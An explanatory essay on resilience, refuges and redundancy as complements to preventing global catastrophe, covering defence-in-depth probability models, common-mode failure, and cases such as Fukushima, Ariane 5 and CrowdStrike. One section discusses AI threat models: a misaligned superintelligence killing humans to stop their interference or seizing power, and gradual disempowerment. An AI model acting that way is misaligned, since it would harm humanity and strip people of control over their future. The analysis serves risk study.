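# Resilience, redundancy and refuges as complements to preventing catastrophe

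## What resilience means and which catastrophes it is for

Resilience, in the study of global catastrophes, is the ability to survive a catastrophe and recover from it. Governments, companies and individuals build it by digging shelters, storing food and seeds, and keeping spare sources of power. More distant proposals include settlements on other planets. Redundancy means having more than one unit able to do a job, so that the job continues if one is lost. A refuge is a place designed or suited to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and to help recovery afterwards. Neither makes a catastrophe less likely, as prevention aims to do, so a society with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on prevention and how much on resilience.

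### Three layers of defence

Harmful events happen all the time, and many are unprecedented in some way, but very few have a real chance of causing human extinction. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) attribute this to three layers of defence that a disaster has to get past. Prevention makes catastrophes less likely to start. Response stops one that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction.

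A fire in a block of flats illustrates prevention, response and resilience. Prevention is a cooker that switches itself off before the oil ignites. If the oil does catch fire, the response is the extinguisher, the fire door and the fire brigade, which save the building even if one flat burns out. If the whole building burns, resilience is the stairs that get the residents out, the relatives who take them in, the copies of their papers in another town and the insurance that pays for new homes. The fire door counts as response even though builders install it years before the fire, because it limits a fire that has already begun. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place advance mitigation of a catastrophe in the second layer, response, for the same reason.

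Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the boundaries between stages are not sharp and that one measure may help at several of them. They also use "resilience" more narrowly than usual, to mean the ability of humanity as a whole to recover in a way that secures its long-term survival. The United Nations applies the word to any system or community, and includes resisting and absorbing a shock as well as recovering from it, so a sea wall or a hospital generator would count. Humanity's recovery may depend on this wider kind of resilience, since people would need working farms, power grids and clinics to recover. But a town can be very well prepared for floods and add almost nothing to the survival of the species.

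The third layer already offers fairly good protection, though no one planned it. People live all over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years of food stored. To end humanity, a catastrophe would have to kill everyone or keep the survivors from ever recovering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate a danger's chance of causing extinction by multiplying its chances of getting past each layer. They conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

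### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people have in mind when they speak of the end of humanity. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Collapse means that some people survive but lose the institutions and industry on which their civilization runs. It is irreversible if the survivors have permanently lost the capacity to build a viable civilization again, even one unlike the present one. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, and may be numerous, healthy and rich, but have permanently lost any real influence over the future.

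None of these three outcomes implies another. A collapse leaves survivors in many places, some of whom never relied much on the systems that failed, so an argument that collapse leads to extinction needs a further mechanism that kills the survivors. Extinction could happen without a prior collapse if something killed everyone quickly. Disempowerment requires no disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that permanence needs separate evidence, because a society that has not recovered after a century may still recover, and people who have handed many decisions to machines have not lost their influence so long as they can take those decisions back. Their analysis is conceptual and assigns no probabilities to the outcomes.

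*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) examines how a shock turns into a collapse. Hanson, an economist, starts from the fact that a modern economy needs a constant supply of electricity, water, food, transport and much else, and that a long failure of any one of these can bring down the rest. A severe crisis also changes people's incentives. In ordinary times they keep their word partly because others will remember if they don't. When their lives are at stake, the immediate gain from a theft or a bribe matters more, and others, expecting this, stop investing in anything that somebody could steal. The damage can then grow far larger than the original shock. Hanson's historical cases include the Maya, whom a century of reduced rain apparently drove from their cities despite their long experience with drought and irrigation. In his illustrative model of a near-extinction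 disaster, only one in fifty survivors of the event itself also survives the social collapse that follows. He calls the curve behind that ratio speculative and the whole analysis very crude.

Hanson also explains that extinction deserves separate treatment because it prevents all later generations from existing. Someone who counted only deaths would see little difference between a disaster that killed 99% of the population and one that killed 99.9%. But for anyone who gives weight to later generations, the last few survivors matter far more than their number suggests. Most of the case for refuges rests on this argument.

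### Five ways a catastrophe can end humanity

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks by the last step from global catastrophe to extinction, which they call the endgame. A catastrophe can kill everyone directly, or it can leave the survivors unable to carry on. To kill everyone directly, it has to reach everyone. This can happen if the danger is everywhere, if it travels with people, or if someone goes looking for the survivors. It could also hit every last person by chance, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set this case aside as too unlikely.

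A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Examples are a deadly gamma-ray burst that hits the whole planet and a lethal toxin that spreads through the atmosphere in large enough amounts. A self-sufficient settlement on another planet could survive such a catastrophe.

A vector risk reaches people because they carry it with them. The obvious case is a deadly pandemic whose symptoms take so long to appear that it spreads everywhere before anyone reacts. Harmful ideas, and devices that people take wherever they go, could also be vector risks. An isolated community that can feed itself and has no contact with carriers would stop such a risk from reaching everyone.

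An agency risk comes from an actor, which could be a human group or a machine, that tries to reach everyone and can adapt to survival plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, such as permanently staffed underground refuges, might help. But any such measure has to work against an opponent who may have expected it.

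A habitat risk ruins the environment. For example, dust from a large asteroid impact could keep crops from growing for many years, and people who survived the blast would starve. Self-sufficient shelters and ways of producing food with little sunlight would prevent this starvation.

A capability risk removes something that a society needs to last, and may take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction. Collapse is the most important example. The survivors never rebuild, or rebuild something weaker, and are later killed by a disaster that an advanced civilization could have averted. Recovery would prevent this, so the remedy is to preserve the knowledge, tools and organization that survivors need.

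The distinction between habitat and capability risks is loose, and the paper presents it that way. The paper also treats how often a collapse would be permanent as an open question. If societies nearly always recover, even enormous destruction adds little to the risk of extinction, and attention should go to the dangers that would kill everyone directly.

Refuges were proposed as protection against several of these dangers at once, some years before anyone had classified the dangers in this way. Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), observed that governments had bunkers for their leaders and remote stores for crop seeds, but that he knew of no "self-sufficient, remote, permanently occupied refuge" to protect humanity from a range of extinction events. He thought that building one on Earth might be more cost-effective than building one in space, and he cited Hanson's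 idea that as few as 100 people could make a difference. Hanson had worked out when a refuge is worth having. If a person's chance of living depends almost entirely on the strength of the disaster, nearly every disaster leaves either a great many people or nobody, and a refuge changes nothing. If people differ widely in their ability to withstand it, some disasters will leave a population close to the minimum from which humanity can recover, and a few well-protected people could be enough to make recovery possible. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argued from engineering practice. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in unforeseen ways, so they install barriers, such as lifeboats, that limit the damage whatever the cause. Jebari proposed isolated underground shelters as a similar barrier against unforeseen extinction events. He wanted people living in them all the time, because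 a shelter that fills up only after the alarm may let the infection in with the last arrivals. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, compared the three proposals and objected that existing bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already do part of the job.

### Five catastrophes of the AI era

AI could contribute to catastrophes that end in different ways, and resilience is much more useful against some than others. Five cases cover the main differences: an engineered pandemic made with AI's help, a failure of infrastructure that depends on AI or is attacked by it, a great war that AI helps cause, a violent takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, and a gradual loss of human control without mass death.

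The pandemic is the easiest catastrophe to classify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list terrorists releasing an engineered pathogen as a vector risk, and the pathogen would reach people in the same way if an AI system had helped design it. The evidence that AI could give such help is real but indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help. Resilience matters here because a pathogen that caused a global catastrophe would still have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples before it ended the species.

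Infrastructure failure is a capability risk, if it is an extinction risk at all. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Infrastructure could also fail by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same models or decision systems. A long loss of power or water over a wide area could set off the kind of collapse that Hanson describes. But nobody would be hunting down survivors, and the soil and climate would be unchanged. In most scenarios, people would suffer badly and then repair the damage. The failure would be a capability risk only if the collapse became permanent.

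War can fall into more than one class. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two nuclear wars. In the first, a faulty early-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, the country fires, and the survivors cannot grow food in the nuclear winter that follows. This is a habitat risk. In the second, a conventional war escalates to a nuclear exchange, and people survive whatever happens to the climate, but civilization never recovers. This is a capability risk. AI could help start either war, for instance as the faulty warning system, but the class depends on what the weapons do to the climate. Neither war needs to kill everyone directly. Beckstead cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Russians would die in the first thirty days of an all-out nuclear war between the two countries. Even this appalling toll would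 leave very many survivors whom food stores and recovery plans could help.

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, pursuing goals that conflict with theirs. If it set out to kill everyone, it would be an agency risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give almost the same example, in which an AI agent kills humans to keep them from interfering with its objectives. Unlike a virus or a winter, the AI could work out where people might hide, and Beckstead doubts that refuges would be of much use against such a powerful hostile force. If people instead died because the AI had altered the environment for its own purposes, without pursuing them, the last step would look more like a habitat risk. If it took power and let them live, the outcome would be permanent disempowerment, which fits none of the five classes.

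Gradual loss of control leaves the same gap. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could displace human labour and thought in one domain after another until people no longer steer the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that this undesigned safeguard weakens as the need disappears. The process does not require any single breakthrough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems seize control suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds no single agent or defining event behind the process, though in its version people who have lost their jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive, which would lead to mass death.

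Disempowerment without mass death does not fit a classification built for extinction, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly exclude other permanent losses of human potential. The closest class is capability risk, since one of their examples is a social order that can no longer adapt to new circumstances, but that class also ends in extinction, whereas a disempowered humanity might survive indefinitely. A refuge would not help, because there would be no alarm to signal when to close it, and a group that stayed inside for thirty years would come out alive into a world that people no longer run. The useful preparations are decision rights that people still exercise, replacements for the AI systems they depend on, and institutions that can change the arrangement while change is still possible.

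## How layers of defence combine

For a catastrophe that could end in extinction, the value of strengthening one layer of defence depends on how often the other two fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who multiply the chances of getting past each layer, apply the calculation to one danger over a fixed period, say until 2100. Let c be the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The chance of extinction is then

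p = c · g · e

The formula holds even if the layers do not fail independently, because g and e are conditional probabilities, each based only on cases that got past the earlier layers. For example, a hypothetical danger might have c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1. Of 1,000 worlds facing it, 200 would suffer a catastrophe, 100 of those would suffer a global one, and humanity would go extinct in 10, so p is 1%.

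### The halving rule

Halving any one of the three factors halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to consider how many times they can halve each factor with the money they have, rather than how many percentage points they can take off it. Equal percentage-point cuts to different factors can have very different effects on p. In the example, cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.5 percentage points, cutting g by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2 percentage points, and cutting e by 0.1 reduces it to zero. Planners can also compare halvings without agreeing on the size of p, because halving e is worth as much as halving c whether the danger's total chance of causing extinction is 1% or 0.01%.

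A layer that almost always fails may be a poor place to spend resources. Extinction requires every layer to fail, so the weakest layer is not necessarily the one to strengthen first, as it would be in a chain, which breaks when any link does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Astronomers can search for it and engineers may learn to deflect it, which lowers c, and governments can secure food production, which lowers e. But an impact big enough to cause a catastrophe would very probably cause a global one, so g is close to 1, and it is unclear what anyone could do about that. Halving a g of 0.98 would require the response to succeed in 51 cases out of 100 instead of 2, while halving an e of 0.1 would require resilience to succeed in 95 instead of 90.

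Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that a layer's probability of failure may be much harder to halve when it is near 100%. But some layers perform badly only because nobody has worked on them, and the first halving may then take little effort.

Costs also rise as a layer improves, because planners use up the easy measures first. Suppose that the first halving costs $2 billion for e, $3 billion for c and $10 billion for g, and that each further halving of the same factor costs three times as much as the last. A society with $5 billion should halve e and c once each, which brings p from 1% to 0.25%. With $20 billion, it should halve both again and still spend nothing on response. The first halving of g becomes worth buying at $30 billion and brings p to about 0.03%. These invented prices illustrate why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading money over all three layers only to those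 who can spend a lot in total.

### Substitutes and complements

In the example, cutting c from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the chance of extinction, p, by 0.005. If e has already fallen by half, to 0.05, the same cut lowers p by only 0.0025. Economists call two goods substitutes when having more of one makes an extra unit of the other less valuable, as with tea and coffee. Prevention and resilience are substitutes in this sense, although both are useful. Making both cuts lowers p by 0.0075, while the two gains measured separately would add up to 0.01.

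How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone dividing a fixed budget between prevention and resilience against this danger can ignore it, because halving c still halves the remaining risk. But it matters to someone choosing between preventing this danger and, say, building hospitals, because better resilience has made prevention worth less in absolute terms.

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew a similar distinction in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. Prevention is self-protection against a global catastrophe, while resilience resembles self-insurance because it limits the damage. Courbage's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (2001) restates their main result, which is that market insurance is a substitute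 for self-insurance but can be a complement to self-protection. When market insurance and self-protection are complements, people who buy more of one also want more of the other.

The blog Healthcare Economist explains that a fairly priced premium falls when the customer takes more care, so insurance can encourage care. If the insurer cannot see the care, it gives no discount, and insurance then discourages care because it narrows the gap between the customer's income in good times and in bad. The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* quotes a later paper by Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in which insurance likewise encourages self-protection only if insurers monitor and reward it.

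Nobody sells insurance against a global catastrophe, but a country can insure itself by stockpiling goods, and it can save less each year if it also makes disasters rarer. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year and suffers the same loss each time. Dikes 6 feet tall reduce the floods to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet tall to one in eleven. To have 100 pounds of goods ready for a flood year, the island must save 100 pounds in every dry year if it has no dikes, 20 pounds with the lower dikes and 10 pounds with the higher ones.

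A government can neglect prevention if one ministry builds the dikes and another keeps the stockpile. At a fair and constant price, the stockpile ministry will save enough to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one. The dike ministry then sees no harm left to prevent and builds nothing, unless it counts what its dikes would save on the stockpile. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard and conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to insurance and too little to reducing the chance of disaster.

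This theoretical result holds only if the country can fully make up for the loss. Stored food cannot compensate anyone for extinction, so we should not expect resilience to replace prevention completely, but it could still weaken prevention. In the example, halving e achieves nothing if people feel so much safer that c rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

### When preventing catastrophes lowers the survival rate

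The halving rule takes for granted that a change in one factor leaves the others as they were. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why this can be false even if nobody becomes careless. They write the total risk as

P(E) = p_cat · (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without the catastrophe)

Here E covers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. p_cat is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe and corresponds to c · g. Q_cat is the chance of escaping all three outcomes after such a catastrophe, so 1 − Q_cat corresponds to e, broadened to include collapse and disempowerment. The last term covers routes to E that involve no such catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of control.

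Q_cat is an average over all the catastrophes that might happen. If a measure mainly prevents catastrophes that people would have survived, the remaining ones are worse on average and Q_cat falls, even though the world is safer. Similarly, the death rate on hospital wards rises if doctors start treating mild cases at home.

Suppose global catastrophes are either mild or grave, and at most one occurs in the period. The mild type has an 8% chance of occurring and ends in permanent loss 5% of the time. The grave type has a 2% chance of occurring and ends in permanent loss 30% of the time. Together they give the same totals as before, a 10% chance of a global catastrophe and a 1% chance of permanent loss.

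| Measure | Chance of mild type | Chance of grave type | Chance of either | Survival rate | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 10% | 90% | 1.00% |
| Prevent mainly the mild type | 3% | 2% | 5% | 85% | 0.75% |
| Halve both types | 4% | 1% | 5% | 90% | 0.50% |
| Prevent mainly the grave type | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 93.5% | 0.55% |

Preventing mainly the mild type halves the number of catastrophes but cuts the total risk only to 0.75%, not the 0.5% a planner would expect from the halving rule, because e rises from 10% to 15%. Preventing mainly the grave type stops far fewer catastrophes but reduces the total risk much more. A fall in the survival rate therefore doesn't prove that resilience has got worse, nor does a rise prove that refuges or food stores work. Sienicki and Sienicki advise comparing the total risk before and after, and using the survival rate only as part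 of that comparison.

### One danger at a time

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that their formula extends easily to several dangers, with a separate c, g and e for each, though they do not discuss how to divide money between them. The extension matters for resilience because preventive measures often work against only one danger, while survival measures often work against many. A telescope that finds asteroids lowers c only for asteroids. A food reserve could lower e for an asteroid winter, a nuclear winter and a huge volcanic eruption, so analysing only one of these dangers would understate its value.

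Adding up separate analyses also has a flaw, which Martin and Pindyck (2015) demonstrate with a small example in *Averting Catastrophes*. Two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society pays to stop them, and each would halve consumption. If only one threatened, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and at the later date, to avert it. If the other was also going to happen, they would give up 40%, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption would matter more to them. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, well short of twice 40%.

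Now suppose each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to avert. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because people would give up 40% to avert either catastrophe alone. Yet society does best by averting just one. After paying for the first, people would give up at most 33% of what remains to avert the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. Martin and Pindyck model losses of consumption, and the effect is strong only when projects are large compared with the economy, or small but numerous. A programme of refuges, food systems and settlements on other planets might meet one of these conditions, but a seed vault meets neither.

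### Layers that affect one another

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis also leaves out interactions between layers. In their example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic are a response that slows the spread, but they may also weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment that would stop the disease from being fatal. They could also happen to hinder terrorists. Sienicki and Sienicki add that layers often share institutions, infrastructure and experts, so money spent on one layer may strengthen another or take staff away from it, and a single cause can break several layers together.

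The formula p = c · g · e still holds, since it only multiplies conditional probabilities. But a planner cannot work out the effect of a measure by changing one factor and copying the other two from last year's estimate.

### Whether earlier layers deserve more money

The formula counts only extinction. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 worlds suffer a global catastrophe and 90 of those survive it, many after enormous loss of life. Halving c would spare half of these 90 worlds the catastrophe, whereas halving e may not save anyone in them. A society that also cares about these deaths has a reason to move money towards prevention and response.

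In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, an online forum post, Vasco Grilo accepts that equal relative cuts in c, g and e reduce the chance of extinction equally, but he doubts that this chance is the right thing to measure. He would instead compare the expected long-term value of saving a life at each level of severity. He suspects that prevention should get more money than response, and response more than resilience, because people use the earlier layers more often.

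Grilo's argument for this conclusion depends on his model of severity. Frequency alone does not support the conclusion, because the product already accounts for frequency by counting e only in the fraction c · g of cases in which a global catastrophe occurs. Grilo measures severity by r, the ratio of the population before a catastrophe to the population after it. He assumes that the benefit of saving a life is proportional to r, while the cost is constant. He also assumes that r follows a power law, under which the chance of exceeding a given r falls as r^−α. The probability density then falls as r^−(α+1), so the density multiplied by the benefit falls as r^−α.

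Grilo estimates α from forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 9.05% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction. These figures imply an α of 0.153. At r = 1,000, where one person in a thousand is left, the value of preparing to save a life is about 35% of its value in normal times. Forecasts from the tournament's experts give 56%, and Grilo's own guess of a 0.1% risk of extinction gives 11.5%.

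These percentages compare equal steps in r, such as from 1 to 2 and from 1,000 to 1,001. Comparing tenfold ranges of r instead reverses the order. On the superforecasters' figures, a catastrophe with r between 100 and 1,000 is about 30% less likely than one with r between 10 and 100, but under Grilo's assumption each life saved in it is worth ten times as much. Nothing in the model favours equal steps over tenfold ranges, so it does not establish that the earlier layers deserve more.

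Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a different objection in a comment on Grilo's post. He wrote that Grilo's result depends heavily on the power law, which makes the very largest events rare by assumption. In some fields the largest events are bigger than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict, usually because a different mechanism produces them, and a powerful new technology could be such a mechanism. Grilo replied that the largest events can also be rarer than a power law predicts, as he had found for the deadliest wars. There are no data on catastrophes that kill most of humanity, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, so the choice of curve has to rest on theory.

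## Common-mode failure and the limits of redundancy

Suppose a hospital has a generator that fails in one power cut out of ten. If generators fail independently, their chances of failure multiply, so a second generator of the same kind cuts the chance of a blackout from 10% to 1%, and a third cuts it to 0.1%. But if all three draw from one tank of dirty fuel, having three is no better than having one. When one shared cause makes several supposedly independent units fail, it is called a common-mode failure, and it limits how much safety extra units can add.

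### The β-factor model

The simplest way to put shared causes into the calculation is the β-factor model, which engineers first proposed for nuclear plants and now also use in the railway and process industries. Let q be the chance that a single unit fails when someone needs it, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting every unit at once. A unit then fails from a shared cause with probability βq and for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)q. All n units fail if the shared cause strikes or if each of them fails for its own reasons:

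P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The formula is approximate because it double-counts the rare cases in which the shared cause occurs and all the units also fail independently. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.01, and two units both fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8%. A third unit lowers this to about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if all failures were independent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so no number of extra units can bring the total below 1%.

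| Number of units | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.10% | 1.00% |

Adding a third unit to a two-unit system with a β of 10% lowers the failure probability to about 1.1%, and so does keeping two units and cutting β to 1%. Cutting β leaves more room for improvement, because adding a third unit later lowers the probability to 0.2%, whereas adding a fourth unit with β still at 10% barely lowers it.

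Engineers seldom have enough data to measure β directly, because redundant equipment rarely fails all at once. The international standard IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating it, in an annex on hardware-related common-cause failures (IEC 2010). According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, the engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence and adds up the scores. Good scores give a β as low as 0.5% for the electronics that make a decision and 1% for sensors and valves. Poor scores give 5% and 10% respectively. Nuclear analysts who lack data on a component have often started from a β of about 10%.

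In the β-factor model, a shared cause disables either every unit or none, but a real flood may disable three pumps out of five. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that American nuclear risk assessments now mostly use finer models, which give separate probabilities for two, three or more units failing together. Kelly and Hemphill compared several methods on simulated plant data and found that the β-factor technique tends to overstate the danger. The 1% floor therefore illustrates how the curve levels off, but the real floor may be lower for a large group of units.

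### Fukushima, Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea wall and left only one of the plant's 13 generators able to supply power. Most of the generators were in basements, and many also needed seawater pumps on the shore for cooling. A few stayed dry, but the water reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. The generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood higher up. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, which the operators brought safely under control.

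The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces how both stopped about 37 seconds into the rocket's first flight. A routine that aligned the units before launch was set to keep running for some 40 seconds after lift-off. This had been useful on the older Ariane 4 if the countdown stopped at the last moment, but Ariane 5 didn't need it. Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the routine produced a number too large for the 16-bit format into which the software tried to convert it. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed 72 milliseconds later. The flight computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the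 engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

Neither of Ariane 5's inertial reference units was broken. Engineers had designed the shutdown rule for random hardware faults, against which a standby unit is an excellent defence. The inquiry board found that the whole programme was biased towards guarding against such faults. The engineers had looked for data conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed the values would stay within safe limits. Testing the units against Ariane 5's own trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody did this.

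The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused a similar failure across much of the world on 19 July 2024. Its protective software, which runs deep inside the operating system, frequently receives files describing new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file had 21 fields while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This mismatch did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which matched any value. Then a new file required a specific match in field 21. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, read beyond the end of its data and crashed the computer. According to The Hacker News (2024), the update disabled millions of Windows devices.

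CrowdStrike had a second line of defence, a program that validated each file before release. But that program was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. The company's tests had also used wildcards. Several checks therefore failed for related reasons, much as several generators can. Machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use that type of file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. The company has since begun sending such files to a small group of machines first and waiting before sending them to more. A bad update can then fail on a few machines while the rest, though otherwise identical, still run the old version.

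### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Different code in Ariane's two guidance units might have saved the rocket. Software engineers had proposed a similar approach, called N-version programming, in the 1970s. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability assumes that versions written independently will also fail independently.

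Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

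Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. The common faults turned up at both universities, so the coincidences did not come from students at one university sharing a teacher's habits.

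About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Some tasks are harder than others, so programmers working independently can make mistakes in the same places. Different faults can also make programs fail together. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describes programs that failed on the same inputs because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code.

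Knight and Leveson's critics, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, blamed the students' methods and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that failures were not independent. They added that they had never called the technique useless. A single program in their experiment failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a vote among three cut that to about 40. But their published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million cases, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

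Independence is also hard to prove when the stakes are highest. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions of an extremely reliable system fail independently. If two versions should fail together only once in a billion hours, no one could test them long enough to expect to see such a failure.

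### When more units reduce safety

In the β-factor model, an extra unit may be useless but never does harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards, but Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) calls the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

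Common-mode error here means that an added unit also adds a new way to destroy the whole system. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its thrust, but it is more likely to have an engine fire that brings it down. Similarly, an extra guard may be a traitor who helps the attackers from inside. Suppose that each unit has a 10% chance of failing without affecting the others and a 0.5% chance of failing in a way that disables all the others. The total failure rate is then about 2% with two units, 1.6% with three, 2% with four and nearly 5% with ten.

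Shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to do the job. Overcompensation is a response to feeling safe. An operator who trusts the backup may run the main machine harder or inspect it less often, and so lose the safety margin that the backup provided.

Ghaffarzadegan built these ideas into a computer simulation in which administrators hire guards whenever security seems too low. When the ability to vet and supervise guards did not grow with their number, infiltration became more likely, security fell, and administrators hired still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a reversal, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms can produce the result he feared, but it is not based on empirical measurements of guards, so it cannot show how often this happens.

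In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added colleague lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the best force has two guards and succeeds 84% of the time, while a force of six is worthless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that this result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every colleague added. By the same calculation, the best force then has five guards and succeeds about 92% of the time, and larger forces get worse only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's success rate climbs to nearly 100% as guards are added and stays there.

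Bunn thought the gentler curves more plausible, since many facilities with experience of the problem employ large forces. He also pointed out that a site with enough staff can protect itself against a traitor by insisting that nobody does a critical job alone. And guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, so a bigger force may make each guard more willing to fight. But he admitted that nobody had public data on the true curve, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks. His reply weakens the claim that extra guards will usually do harm, but not Sagan's main point that people who know about one another are not independent parts.

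Engineers guard against common-mode error by making the units different and keeping them apart. Separation and diversity are the first two headings in *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, a checklist for estimating β. The criteria include whether the units stand in separate rooms or buildings, whether one is electronic and another mechanical, and whether separate people developed them without communicating. Fukushima's surviving generator would have scored well. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked apart, yet they made common mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that designers should look for likely shared failures and change the designs to remove them, rather than hope that independent work will produce enough variety. Diversity does little about shirking or overconfidence. It can also increase complexity, because somebody has to maintain several designs and make them work together.

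### Errors that AI models share

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of the same program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. The same idea applies to asking several AI models for advice or using one model to check another's work. The benefit in each case depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

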